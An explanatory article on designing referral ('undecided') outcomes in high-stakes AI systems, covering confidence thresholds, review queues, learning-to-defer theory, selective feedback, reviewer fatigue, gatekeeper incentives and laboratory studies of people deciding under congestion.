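# Designing the undecided outcome and its downstream workflows in high-stakes AI

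## What an undecided outcome is and what happens after it

An undecided outcome is a result that an automated system gives when it does not decide a case and passes it on. A laboratory computer may hold back a blood result, or an image reader may return "unreadable" instead of "healthy" or "diseased". A person, a second test or another unit must then decide the case. Passing the case on is a *referral* (also called deferral or escalation in the research literature), and the *referral rate* is the share of all cases referred. A *gatekeeper* is any person or system, such as a triage nurse, that either resolves a case or refers it to a more specialised stage.

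Machine learning researchers have studied the option to abstain since at least 1970, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). But developers have to build that option into a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a system without an explicit mechanism for handing over can register high uncertainty and continue anyway.

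### Why a system does not decide

Low confidence is the familiar cause of an undecided outcome. The system scores its confidence in its best answer and refers the case for review if the score is below a *confidence threshold* set by the designer. Lowering this threshold reduces referrals. Monitoring systems, such as those that scan bank payments, instead send a case to review when its score exceeds an *alert threshold*, so raising that threshold reduces reviews.

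A case may also lie outside the system's scope. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish novelty rejection from ambiguity rejection, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) locates novelty in regions where the system had little or no training data. For example, a system trained on adult X-rays may receive an infant's X-ray. It may still produce a high score, and the X-ray would then pass a confidence threshold. The designer needs a separate check, and in this example checking the patient's age would be enough.

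An undecided outcome can also come from unusable input. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, distinguish uninterpretable results, such as those from a poor image, from intermediate results, which lie between clearly positive and clearly negative. An intermediate result still carries some information about the patient. The usual response to an uninterpretable result is to repeat the test, provided the failure is unrelated to the disease. If the disease itself made the image unreadable, the failure is a clue that the patient has it.

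Finally, a rule may require confirmation however confident the system is, so changing the confidence threshold does not affect these referrals. Under the EU's AI Act, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from certain biometric identification systems until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for this class of system.

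It is useful to count the causes of undecided outcomes separately, because a single total doesn't show which rule to look at. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Beijing hospital laboratory where fixed rules, with no AI, release thyroid results automatically or hold them for a technologist. After some tuning, 70.0% of the held cases had a value outside a preset range and 26.0% differed too much from the patient's previous result. Instrument and quality-control alerts made up 3.6%, and implausible combinations of hormones made up 0.4%.

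### One patient, from trigger to feedback

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI system to check chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. A radiographer X-rays a man who is short of breath, and the system's confidence in its best answer is 0.71, below the threshold of 0.85. This shortfall is the *trigger* for an undecided outcome. The system should also record the cause, because a radiologist needs to read the X-ray if the cause is "low confidence", while the radiographer needs to retake it if the cause is "film too dark".

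The *holding state* is what happens to the case while it waits. The man lies in a monitored bed with oxygen. In other systems, a vehicle stands still or a post stays online. Waiting imposes a burden in all of these, and the burden need not grow in proportion to the number of cases waiting. A tenth monitored bed, for example, is harder to find than the first. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI tasks that pass to human experts, includes a fixed cost for each review and a holding cost that increases with each further case in the system by at least as much as it did with the one before.

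If a hospital's *queue order* puts suspected collapsed lungs first, a patient with a suspected collapsed lung moves ahead of the four patients whose films were before his, and they wait a little longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates radiology departments that run several AI triage tools at once. Under some settings, waits fell for patients with a condition that one of the tools was designed to detect. Other patients risked delay, which an evaluation confined to the target group would miss.

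The duty radiologist opens the film at 14:24 and sees it with the system's best guess and confidence, the reason for the referral, and last year's film for comparison. What the *reviewer* sees is also a design choice. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for displaying confidence scores, setting a maximum workload per shift and giving reviewers no other duties during review. Reviewers also need the power to *override*, or reject, what the system suggests. This power is easy to grant formally but can be hard to use in practice. EDPS recounts that between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's public employment service could overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

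The hospital's *time limit* is 30 minutes. Under its *overflow rule*, a second radiologist takes the film if the limit passes, and if she is busy too, the emergency physician orders a CT scan without waiting for a reading.

A cap on reviewers' hours is no substitute for an overflow rule. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output with a fixed budget of review time, gives the reason in one line:

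Qₜ₊₁ = max(0, Qₜ + Aₜ − K)

Q is the *backlog*, the referred cases waiting for review, counted here in hours of work. A is the review time that newly arriving cases need in a period, and K is the cap. Reviewers never work more than K, but the formula puts no limit on Q. With a cap of 100 hours a week and 110 hours of arriving work, the backlog grows by 10 hours a week, and after ten weeks a new case waits a week for review. An overflow route also has limited capacity, so a second queue forms if too many cases take it.

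At 14:29 the radiologist finds a small collapse and signs the report. This is the *final decision*, and it carries the radiologist's name. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software, makes the general point that an escalation cannot end in an accountable verdict unless someone can be named as its owner.

The last step is *feedback to the model*. The hospital stores the radiologist's verdict beside the system's guess, for retraining and for judging the threshold. These verdicts cover only the films that somebody reviewed, a condition called *selective feedback*, so errors in the other films stay unseen. *Below-threshold testing* addresses this by having people review a sample of cases that fell just short of the threshold for review. EDPS suggests a broader version, an audit of perhaps 10% of all decision logs. Gao and colleagues report that the Beijing laboratory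 also sampled broadly in its trial phase, when senior technologists rechecked 151 of the 4,540 specimens that the rules had passed and found no misses. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is still compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 2%, which would mean more than 800 misses among the 43,224 specimens that passed in the following three months.

### Accuracy on the decided cases

Suppose the X-ray system decides 900 films out of 1,000 and gets 95% of those right. Its maker can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but that figure leaves out the other 100 patients, including the 58-year-old man. If the reviewers get all 100 right, 955 patients receive a correct answer; if they get half right, 905 do.

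Researchers who study medical tests have long had this problem. Stahlmann and colleagues note that leaving out intermediate results removes patients whose disease is only partly developed, so the test is judged only on clear-cut cases and its accuracy may look too high. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting indeterminate results in a separate row and, as a conservative count, treating each as an error. The X-ray system would then score 85.5%. But Stahlmann and colleagues also cite work in which this convention produced substantially biased estimates, so someone still has to find out what happened in the hundred undecided cases.

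Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, put the human path into the sum. READY is a procedure from the company Scale AI for judging whether an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step work with tools, is fit to deploy. It evaluates the agent and its reviewers together:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the success rate among those cases, h is the success rate of human review on the rest, and R is the overall reliability.

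The test used 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and answers below a confidence threshold were sent to a clinician in a simulated referral. Half the cases were used to set the threshold and the other half to test it. Without referrals, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. At 1,000 cases a day, clinicians would have to review 392 cases from GPT-5.4 or 296 from Sonnet 5.

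Two of the four permitted verdicts were "indeterminate", one for lack of data and one for medical ambiguity, and a correct "indeterminate" counted as a success. Such a verdict is a final answer, whereas an undecided outcome passes the case to a reviewer. Sending every "indeterminate" to review as well did not waste reviewers' time, although the team had expected it to. That policy referred 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for the confidence threshold alone, because the "indeterminate" verdicts were right only about half the time.

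The weak point is h, the probability that review succeeds. No clinician reviewed any cases in the study, and Chatrath and colleagues state that they assumed a value of 90%. When they lowered it to 80%, the average referral rate over all systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. They note that h may change with the difficulty of the referred cases, and they leave delay for the user to specify. Their case study doesn't model a queue or any decline in reviewers' performance over the day.

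### How long the queue gets

A percentage does not define an operating policy until someone turns it into an expected number of human cases, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* insists. So let 1,000 cases arrive over a 7-hour day, and let one reviewer clear 15 an hour, or 105 a day. *Utilisation* is the arriving review work divided by the work reviewers can do in the same time. In the standard single-server model of queueing theory, the mean time from referral to completed review is

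1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

with both rates per hour. At an 8% referral rate, 80 cases a day reach the reviewer, or 11.4 an hour. The difference is 3.6 an hour, and 1 divided by 3.6 is 0.28 hours.

| Referral rate | Reviews needed per day | Utilisation | Mean time to completion | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 76% | 17 minutes | 3 |
| 10% | 100 | 95% | 1.4 hours | 20 |
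| 10.4% | 104 | 99% | 7 hours | 104 |
| 10.5% | 105 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Between the top row and the third, the work rises by 30% and the time by a factor of 25. A queue forms even though the reviewer can clear 105 cases and only 104 arrive, because cases arrive in bunches. The reviewer cannot save idle time from a quiet spell for the next rush, and at 99% utilisation there is hardly any idle time to catch up in.

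The model assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of one another, so surges in which many cases arrive together make things worse. It also assumes a particular spread of review times. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before review begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × mean review time

where ρ is utilisation and v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. The table has v = 1. If a few cases take very long and v rises to 3, the wait at an 8% referral rate doubles, from about 13 minutes to 26, with the same average review time.

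The figures are also long-run averages, and at 10.4% they would take months to reach. A reviewer who starts with no backlog would end the first day with about ten or eleven cases outstanding on average, and the backlog would have to carry over for hundreds of shifts before it came near 104. The 7-hour delay would therefore build up gradually, which probably makes it harder to notice.

### The temptation

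A manager who faces that delay can hire a second reviewer or lower the confidence threshold until the system refers 8% of cases instead of 10.4%. Lowering the threshold removes 24 reviews a day and cuts the long-run mean delay from 7 hours to 17 minutes, with no visible downside. But if the system is wrong on a fifth of those 24 cases, about five errors a day go unnoticed. If reviewers are right nine times in ten, they would have left two or three of the 24 cases wrong anyway, so the lower threshold adds about half as many errors as it first appears to.

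The saving may also be smaller than it looks. Skipping 24 four-minute reviews saves 96 minutes, but if each of the five errors comes back as a complaint or a repeat visit and takes the same reviewer 20 minutes to handle, the rework takes 100. Bartolucci and Vivo build their model around this kind of rework. They also find that the reviewer faces the same temptation as the manager, because the rational policy in their model when the queue is congested is to check fewer of the AI's outputs and to check them less thoroughly.

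Some designs automate the manager's choice. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one with probability 1 − α. The system refers a case to a person unless the set holds exactly one answer. When review capacity runs short, the system raises α, which shrinks the sets so that fewer cases are referred, but also lowers the guaranteed probability.

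Official guidance can also encourage teams to reduce human intervention. According to EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is poorly designed and should not go into production until the risks have been addressed. This is sound engineering advice, but a team can quickly lower its intervention figure by moving the threshold, without improving the design.

Loosening a limit can be right. The Beijing technologists examined 381 held specimens and found 36 (9.4%) that the rules had stopped only because a value lay outside a preset range. They concluded that some ranges were too strict and relaxed them. The share of specimens passing automatically rose from 75.2% to 77.8%, and Gao and colleagues report that median turnaround fell from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes, though they had no control group. The laboratory had good evidence that the old limits stopped too many specimens,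 but less evidence about what the new limits let through, because it rechecked 151 passed specimens before the change and not after it.

### The kinds of evidence

Theory can show where a threshold should sit when reviewers are scarce, given assumptions about how reviewers behave. Laboratory experiments test those assumptions by varying the queue while keeping other conditions fixed, though participants usually have little at stake. Randomised trials compare whole arrangements fairly but seldom show which part of an arrangement produced the effect. Hospital records cover real staff under real workloads, but busy days differ from quiet ones in more ways than queue length. Field studies find problems that nobody had planned to measure, but they typically cover a handful of sites.

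Enforcement files and investigations start from a suspected failure. They can document motives and internal decisions that no organisation would volunteer, but they provide very little evidence of how common such failures are. Incident filings have a similar bias, and the companies involved often write them.

In several of the best-measured cases, people or simple rules fill the role of the AI system. The queue arithmetic applies equally to AI, because it depends only on how many cases arrive and how fast reviewers clear them. It is less certain that reviewers treat a referral from a machine as they would one from a colleague.

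## Theory: when to refer a case if reviewers are scarce

A manager who lowers the confidence threshold to shorten a queue may be letting errors through to save money, or may be making the best use of too few reviewers. Telling which requires comparing the burden of a referral with the harm of the error it might prevent. The oldest rules for this comparison assign every referral the same fixed penalty. Newer ones increase the penalty as the queue grows, and a few also account for reviewers getting tired.

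### Referral at a fixed price

Two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, began the study of classifiers that may leave a case undecided for a fixed cost, according to Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right, c the cost of a wrong answer and d the cost of a referral. Keeping the case costs c × (1 − p) on average, so *Chow's rule* is to refer if

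c × (1 − p) > d

which is the same as p < 1 − d/c. If a wrong answer costs 100 and a referral costs 10, the confidence threshold is 0.90. If a wrong answer costs 1,000, the threshold is 0.99. Only the two costs matter, so a hospital and a web shop that run the same software should probably set it differently. The rule also needs p to be a true probability. A system that reports 0.95 but is right 80% of the time will keep cases that it should refer.

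Chow's rule doesn't account for what a particular reviewer is good at, but *learning to defer* does. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced this approach, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train such a system from samples of an expert's past decisions. The best rule in that setting is to refer a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right about it as the system. Suppose the system is 80% likely to be right about a blurred X-ray and the radiologist 75%. The system should keep the case, although Chow's threshold of 0.90 would send it to review. If the system is 96% likely to be right about another X-ray and the radiologist 99%, the system should refer it.

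Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the system has to learn them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) restates the method, which gives a system that sorts cases into categories one extra output, "refer". In training, every example raises the score of its correct category, but it raises the score of "refer" only if the expert got that example right. Afterwards, the system refers a case if "refer" scores at least as high as every category. The system thus learns where the expert is strong without anyone having to specify it.

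This basic form has no penalty for referral, so the system refers a case for even a one-point advantage. Other versions add a fixed penalty per referral, as Chow did. That penalty is the same whether a film reaches an idle radiologist at nine in the morning or joins fifteen others at noon, even though the noon film will wait much longer and every later film will wait behind it.

### A price that rises with the backlog

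*To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) counts the queue as part of the cost of referring a case. In the paper's model, at most one question arrives in each round. A language model answers it with some level of confidence, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for experts. The system incurs a cost for each wrong answer it accepts, a cost for each review, and a holding cost for each round a question spends in the queue.

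If the system accepts an answer, the expected cost is c × (1 − p), as before. If it refers the question, it pays for the review and also makes the queue one case longer, which raises future costs. Saketos and colleagues call the sum of these the marginal cost of deferral, M(b), where b is the backlog. The best policy is to refer if

c × (1 − p) > M(b)

and dividing by c gives the accuracy threshold:

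refer if p < 1 − M(b)/c

This is Chow's rule with M(b) in place of the fixed d. When c is 100, the threshold is 0.90 if M is 10 and 0.60 if M is 40. Accepting an answer with a 75% chance of being right has an expected loss of 25, so the system should refer it if M is 10 and accept it if M is 40.

An invented example shows how a backlog can raise M from 10 to 40. Suppose each review carries a penalty of 9, each waiting case adds a penalty of 1 per round, and the reviewer finishes a case in half of all rounds. A new case with b others ahead of it then takes 2(b + 1) rounds on average. The waiting penalty starts only in the next round, so it applies 2b + 1 times on average. This gives M(b) = 9 + 2b + 1 = 10 + 2b, which reaches 40 when fifteen cases are waiting. The calculation assumes that no more cases arrive. If more do, M is at least as high, because they must wait behind this one. Saketos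 and colleagues prove that M never falls as the backlog grows.

So referring fewer cases under load can be the best policy. The proof depends on the costs that somebody types in, though, and the threshold is quite sensitive to them:

| Backlog | Threshold with true costs | Threshold if someone doubles the waiting cost | Threshold if someone halves the error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
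| 5 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

With an empty queue, doubling the waiting cost hardly matters. With fifteen cases waiting, it cuts the threshold by more than half.

Saketos and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in a simulation with artificial data. When they raised the holding cost a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.5 per round against an error cost of 2, the referral rate fell from 49.6% to 22.9% and the accuracy of the final answers fell from 91.3% to 81.1%. The language model alone would have scored 67.8%. The algorithm was designed to minimize total cost in every run, so "optimal" policies can differ widely in safety.

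In their tests on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, algorithms that ignored the queue did much worse. A question arrived every round, and experts could handle only about one in five. These algorithms kept the queue full 41% to 56% of the time. Their *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best policy for someone who already knows how accurate the model is, was more than 200 times that of the best queue-aware algorithm. When experts could answer every question before the next one arrived, taking account of the queue brought no benefit.

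This result has two problems in a high-stakes setting. First, the model takes the number of reviewers as given. In the invented example, a reviewer who finished a case in every round would hold M at 9 and the threshold at 0.91, so a threshold that keeps falling to 0.60 is also a reason to hire more reviewers. Second, the rule minimises total cost regardless of who bears it. Two patients with identical X-rays can be treated differently if one arrives at a quiet hour and the other in a rush. A hospital might accept that, but it should be aware that it is doing so.

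### Why two fixed thresholds fail

Lykouris and Weng study the same problem on social media platforms. They cite 2023 figures for Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. They say platforms typically score each post for expected harm and apply two fixed thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

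One problem with this is that expected harm is an average, so it does not show how much posts of the same type vary. Suppose one type of post always does 0.1 units of harm per hour. Its score is near zero, so it goes to review, but the reviewer adds no information. Suppose another type does 3 units of harm per hour three times out of four and 5 units of good the fourth time. Its average is 1 unit of harm per hour, which may be well above the upper threshold. The system would then remove all of these posts, including the valuable quarter that a reviewer could have picked out.

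The other problem is that the thresholds stay fixed while arrivals and staffing change. On a busy evening, too many posts fall between the thresholds and the queue overflows. On a quiet morning, reviewers sit idle while the system misjudges posts just outside that band.

Lykouris and Weng's rule, called BACID, works as follows when the system already knows how harmful each type of post tends to be:

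1. A post arrives, and the system makes a provisional decision to keep it if its type does more good than harm on average and to remove it otherwise. This is the holding state if the post goes to review.
2. The system works out what that decision will cost, on average, if nobody ever checks it. This is the expected loss per period, multiplied by the number of periods for which people will look at the post.
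3. It multiplies this loss by a fixed weight and compares the result with the number of posts of the same type already waiting. If the weighted loss is at least as large, the post joins the queue.
4. When a reviewer is free, the system picks the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed, and the reviewer takes the oldest post of that type.
5. The reviewer sees the true harm and reverses the provisional decision if it was wrong.

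In one of their simulations, for example, a text post is equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good per period, and it lasts 10,000 periods. Either provisional decision loses half a unit per period on average, or 5,000 over the post's life. Multiplying this by the weight, about 0.007, gives 35, so a text post joins the queue if no more than 35 text posts are waiting. A video is harmful 95% of the time and lasts 1,000 periods. Removing it loses only 0.05 per period on average, or 50 in all. The weighted loss is 0.35, so a video joins only if no other video is waiting. Nobody has to adjust a threshold during the evening rush, because a longer queue automatically excludes less valuable reviews.

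Lykouris and Weng measure a policy's regret against an idealised plan with the same review capacity but no review delays. They start with one post arriving per period and a reviewer who finishes a review in half of all periods. If no posts are reviewed, the average regret is at least half of what an unreviewed post loses over its lifetime. If every post is sent for review, the backlog grows without end, the reviewer works on posts that people have stopped looking at, and the average regret is still at least a sixth of that lifetime loss. A fixed threshold is no safer in the worst case, because every post may fall on the side of the threshold that the system does not refer.

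The worst-case regret of each of these simple policies grows in proportion to how long posts last. Under BACID, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts last 100 times as long, the guarantee gets about 10 times worse instead of 100 times. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic policy that stays the same over time can beat square-root growth in general. In a simulation where staffing swung between nine reviewers and two, BACID's regret stayed close to zero. One rival policy adjusted its referrals to the known arrival rates and staffing levels but did much worse, apparently because it ignored the actual queue.

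### Wrongly confident where nobody checks

The analysis so far assumes that the system's accuracy is known. In practice, the system has to estimate it from reviewers' verdicts, and it gets verdicts only on the cases it refers, a problem known as selective feedback. If the estimate is too low for some kind of case, the system keeps referring those cases and the verdicts correct it, but an estimate that is too high is never corrected, because the system stops referring those cases and gets no more verdicts on them.

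A system can wrongly stop referring cases after a single review. Suppose it is right on 60% of a certain kind of case and the threshold is 90%, so all of them should go to review. The system estimates its accuracy as the plain average of the verdicts so far. There is a 60% chance that the first verdict is "correct", which makes the average 100%, and the system then stops referring these cases.

Saketos and colleagues saw this failure in their experiments. Small language models from the Qwen family answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as the confidence level. In 100 runs of an algorithm based on plain averages on one set of mathematics problems, the referral rate ranged from 15% to 31%. Regret, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, ranged from 11 to 10,658. The software and data were the same in every run, and the difference came from luck in the early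 verdicts. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, the runs that referred fewer questions did worse.

Trusting the stated confidence does not solve the problem. On the medical exam questions, the better of two models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. Taking the confidence at face value led to a regret of about 2,580 over 100,000 questions, compared with about 2,240 for the plain average.

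Saketos and colleagues address this problem with a pessimistic algorithm. For each confidence level, it assumes the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the verdicts so far. This assumed accuracy is low when there are few verdicts, so the system keeps referring those cases until it has enough evidence to stop. The algorithm reduced regret on the medical questions to about 100, and a less cautious version reduced it to 40.

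When reviewers are scarce, the system may also get no verdicts on some of the cases it refers. Lykouris and Weng return to the text posts and videos, but now the system doesn't know how harmful either type is. As is common in this field, it makes an optimistic estimate of how useful a review of each type would be. A few videos join the queue for review, but reviewers go to the longest queue, which is always the text queue, so they never reach a video. The system's estimate of the harm from videos stays at its starting value of zero, and it leaves every video online, although 95% of them are harmful. Lykouris and Weng prove that this outcome is almost certain in an example of this kind, and it also occurred in their simulation.

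The proposed remedy is to reserve one place for a post of a type the system cannot yet classify with confidence, and to review that post before all others. Judged on that post alone, the review is a poor use of a reviewer's time, but it helps the system classify later posts correctly.

Both remedies rely on models that assume the accuracy of the system or the harmfulness of a type of case never changes. Once the pessimistic algorithm has enough evidence, it can permanently stop referring a type of case. If the cases then change, it again has no verdicts to learn from. Below-threshold testing would catch the change, as long as the testing never stops.

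### Reviewers who make mistakes and get tired

In both queue models the reviewer is always right. Lykouris and Weng name this among the assumptions they would like to relax, and it is easy to see how much hangs on it. If reviewers are right with probability q, a referral prevents an error only to the extent that q exceeds p, and the rule becomes

refer if p < q − M(b)/c

If q is 0.90, the thresholds in the earlier illustration drop from 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.80 and 0.50. If reviewers also get worse as the queue grows, so that q is 0.75 by the time M reaches 40, the second threshold falls further, to 0.35. A model that assumes perfect reviewers therefore refers too many cases. It also makes a busy review desk look safer than it is, because it counts every referred case as solved.

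Some researchers limit how much work each person gets. Saketos and colleagues describe a method from a 2024 paper by Alves and colleagues that assigns cases to several experts, each with an individual workload limit, using earlier estimates of how often each expert errs. The limit can send a case to the second-best expert because the best one is full. It prevents anyone from being overloaded with cases, but if the error estimates are fixed, an expert's last case before the limit counts as no riskier than the first.

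*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that models how an expert's accuracy changes with the number of cases handled in a session. Accuracy first rises as the expert warms up, then declines along an S-shaped curve towards a floor. In one example curve, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls to a floor of 70%. If that session had 200 cases, the peak would come after 10 referrals, and accuracy would be halfway down, at 85%, after 75. Each referral therefore has a hidden effect on later cases, much like lengthening a queue, because it uses up some of the attention that a harder case may need. FALCON learns when to use that attention, within a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that go to the expert.

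This helps only if the curve is roughly right, and people don't all tire in the same way. Mou and colleagues therefore assume no particular curve. Their system adjusts its referrals according to whether the expert's recent decisions were right. They offer some evidence that the problem is real. In a study they cite, 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people who labelled simple photographs, passed the attention checks, and still lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second half of a session. These nine were singled out because they declined, so they don't show how common decline is.

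Feedback about the expert is also selective, because the system observes her performance only on the cases it refers. If it stops referring cases after a run of mistakes, it will not detect that she has recovered after a break. In Mou and colleagues' design, the last observed result stands until the next referral. Somebody also has to establish whether the expert was right, which is hard if her verdict is the best information available.

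Zhang and colleagues and Mou and colleagues both report higher accuracy than earlier learning-to-defer methods, but neither team tested its system with people reviewing cases live. Zhang and colleagues generated their experts from the same family of curves that FALCON is designed for, which rather favours FALCON, though they report that it also handled fatigue patterns that were not in its training data. Mou and colleagues came closer to real reviewers in one of their three tests, where the simulated expert followed accuracy curves taken from real annotators. Saketos and colleagues used each dataset's answer key in place of experts, and Lykouris and Weng used random numbers in place of reviewers. None of this work can show what a person does when she sees forty cases in the queue. She may speed up, skim, or start agreeing with whatever the system suggested, and none of the models includes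 these effects.

### When the person who sets the threshold does not pay for errors

All of these rules are meant to find the best policy for the organisation as a whole, but the person who decides on referrals may have other interests. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, analysed this problem for human gatekeepers, without AI. In their model, the more complex a customer's problem is, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it without a specialist. The firm can work out its ideal referral rate, but only the gatekeeper knows how complex each problem is and how good he is at solving it, so the firm has to use pay to influence his decisions.

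An invented example shows how pay can go wrong in this setting. An attempt by the gatekeeper costs 10 and a specialist costs 50. If the attempt fails, the customer still needs the specialist and also suffers 30 units of harm. An attempt at a problem with a failure chance of x therefore costs 10 + 80x on average, which is less than the 50 for a referral when x is below 0.5. The gatekeeper should attempt those problems and refer the rest. If all values of x are equally common, he should refer half the customers, and the average cost across all customers is 40.

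If the worker is paid for each problem he solves, he attempts every problem, because an attempt might earn him something and a referral earns him nothing. If he is instead paid for each customer he sees, and referring is quicker than trying, he refers everyone. The average cost rises to 50 in both cases.

Shumsky and Pinker show that paying a gatekeeper a bonus based only on his referral rate does not always bring the firm the best result, and that the firm may also have to add a suitable bonus for customer volume. Volume pay did damage by itself in the invented example, but it can help when balanced with a referral-rate bonus. If gatekeepers differ in ability, the firm can offer two contracts and let each type choose the one that suits it, or design a single contract that works for both types.

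The manager of an automated system is in a similar position to the gatekeeper. Suppose that her employer judges her on throughput, and that a missed error costs the organisation and its customers 100. Only 20 of this reaches her, through complaints traced to her department. The rest falls on patients who never find out, or on another department's budget. She can follow the queue-aware rule and still refer too few cases, because her c is 20 rather than 100. With the costs from the earlier example, her threshold is 0.50 when the queue is empty, where it should be 0.90. Once five cases are waiting, M has reached 20 and she refers nothing, although the threshold should be 0.80.

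She may not be aware of the gap. She sees the queue every day but rarely sees the missed errors, so an honest estimate of c from her own experience would probably be too low.

An employer that uses an automated gatekeeper has one advantage over the firm in Shumsky and Pinker's model. The system can log its confidence in every case and every change to the threshold, whereas a human gatekeeper's sense of how hard a problem was goes unrecorded. But the log will show that referrals fell as the queue grew, which would also happen under the best policy. To tell a sensible response from a self-serving one, the employer needs to know which values of c and the waiting cost were used to set the threshold, and it has to ask for them before the queue builds up.

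## Laboratory experiments on people working under a queue

Under the queue-aware rules of the previous section, a system refers fewer cases as the backlog grows. Reviewers face a similar choice within each case, between deciding now and gathering more information while the queue gets longer. In laboratory experiments, people adjust to the queue too little. Their accuracy also depends on what the screen shows and on which cases the system sends them.

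### When to stop testing

Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, worked out the best policy for choosing when to stop testing and decide. In their model, customers keep arriving, and an agent runs imperfect tests to find out which of two types each customer is. After every test, she updates the probability that the customer is of a given type. She should keep testing while this probability lies inside a certain interval and decide once it falls outside. The interval shrinks as congestion grows and, under some further conditions, as she runs more tests on the customer.

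Suppose a triage nurse knows that half of her patients have an infection, and her test is right 80% of the time. One positive result raises the probability of infection to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. If she keeps testing while the probability is between 10% and 90%, she stops when one kind of result leads the other by two. She needs about three tests per patient and is right 94% of the time. If she narrows the interval to 25–75%, she stops after one test and is right 80% of the time. Each test takes five minutes, and a new patient arrives every 12 minutes. The wider interval takes almost 15 minutes per patient, so she can use it only while the queue is short.

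Alizamir and colleagues also find that congestion can make it right to decide against the test results. If 20% of patients are infected and the test is right 70% of the time, one positive result raises the probability of infection to only 37%. A nurse would test again if the waiting room were empty, but when it is full, she may have to treat the patient as uninfected despite the positive result.

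Kremer and de Véricourt (2023) compared people with a policy of this kind in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*. Participants diagnosed cases while unattended ones accumulated. More information improved a diagnosis but could take time to get. Participants could also diagnose without testing, or stop waiting for a result and decide without it.

When few cases were waiting and information was cheap, participants stopped too early. When the queue was long, they were too slow to take the shortcuts that the best policy required. They had both lower accuracy and higher congestion costs than under the best policy, whereas rushing would have caused more errors but kept the queue short.

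Kremer and de Véricourt list task completion bias and path-dependent decision-making among the paper's themes. Task completion bias is the urge to finish what you have started, for example by waiting for a test result because you have already ordered it. A decision is path-dependent if it depends on how the person reached the current situation. Two nurses with the same belief, the same queue and the same number of completed tests should do the same thing, even if one queue has just doubled and the other halved.

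These findings suggest that a review desk may lose as much accuracy in quiet hours, when reviewers have time for a second look but don't take it, as in busy hours, when they might skim. Requiring a minimum check in quiet periods would be an easy remedy to try.

Monetary penalties can distort the choice further. In *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, by Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, online participants played call-centre agents who could try to solve a customer's problem or transfer the customer to an expert. Their behaviour moved in the direction the paper's model predicted, but not always by the predicted amount. Transfer rates were disproportionately low when there were monetary penalties. An employer that uses a model to set such a penalty, as in Shumsky and Pinker's work on gatekeepers' pay, may therefore get fewer transfers than it intended.

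Load also changes how people use an algorithm. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants served arriving customers and could follow an algorithm's advice. The experiment had roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. Participants were more willing to follow the advice when the load was high and when the algorithm was better. Those with the better algorithm gave better recommendations than people with no algorithm, while those with the worse one gave slightly worse recommendations. But participants were reluctant to use the advice to decide quickly, so adding an algorithm may shorten a queue less than its buyer expects.

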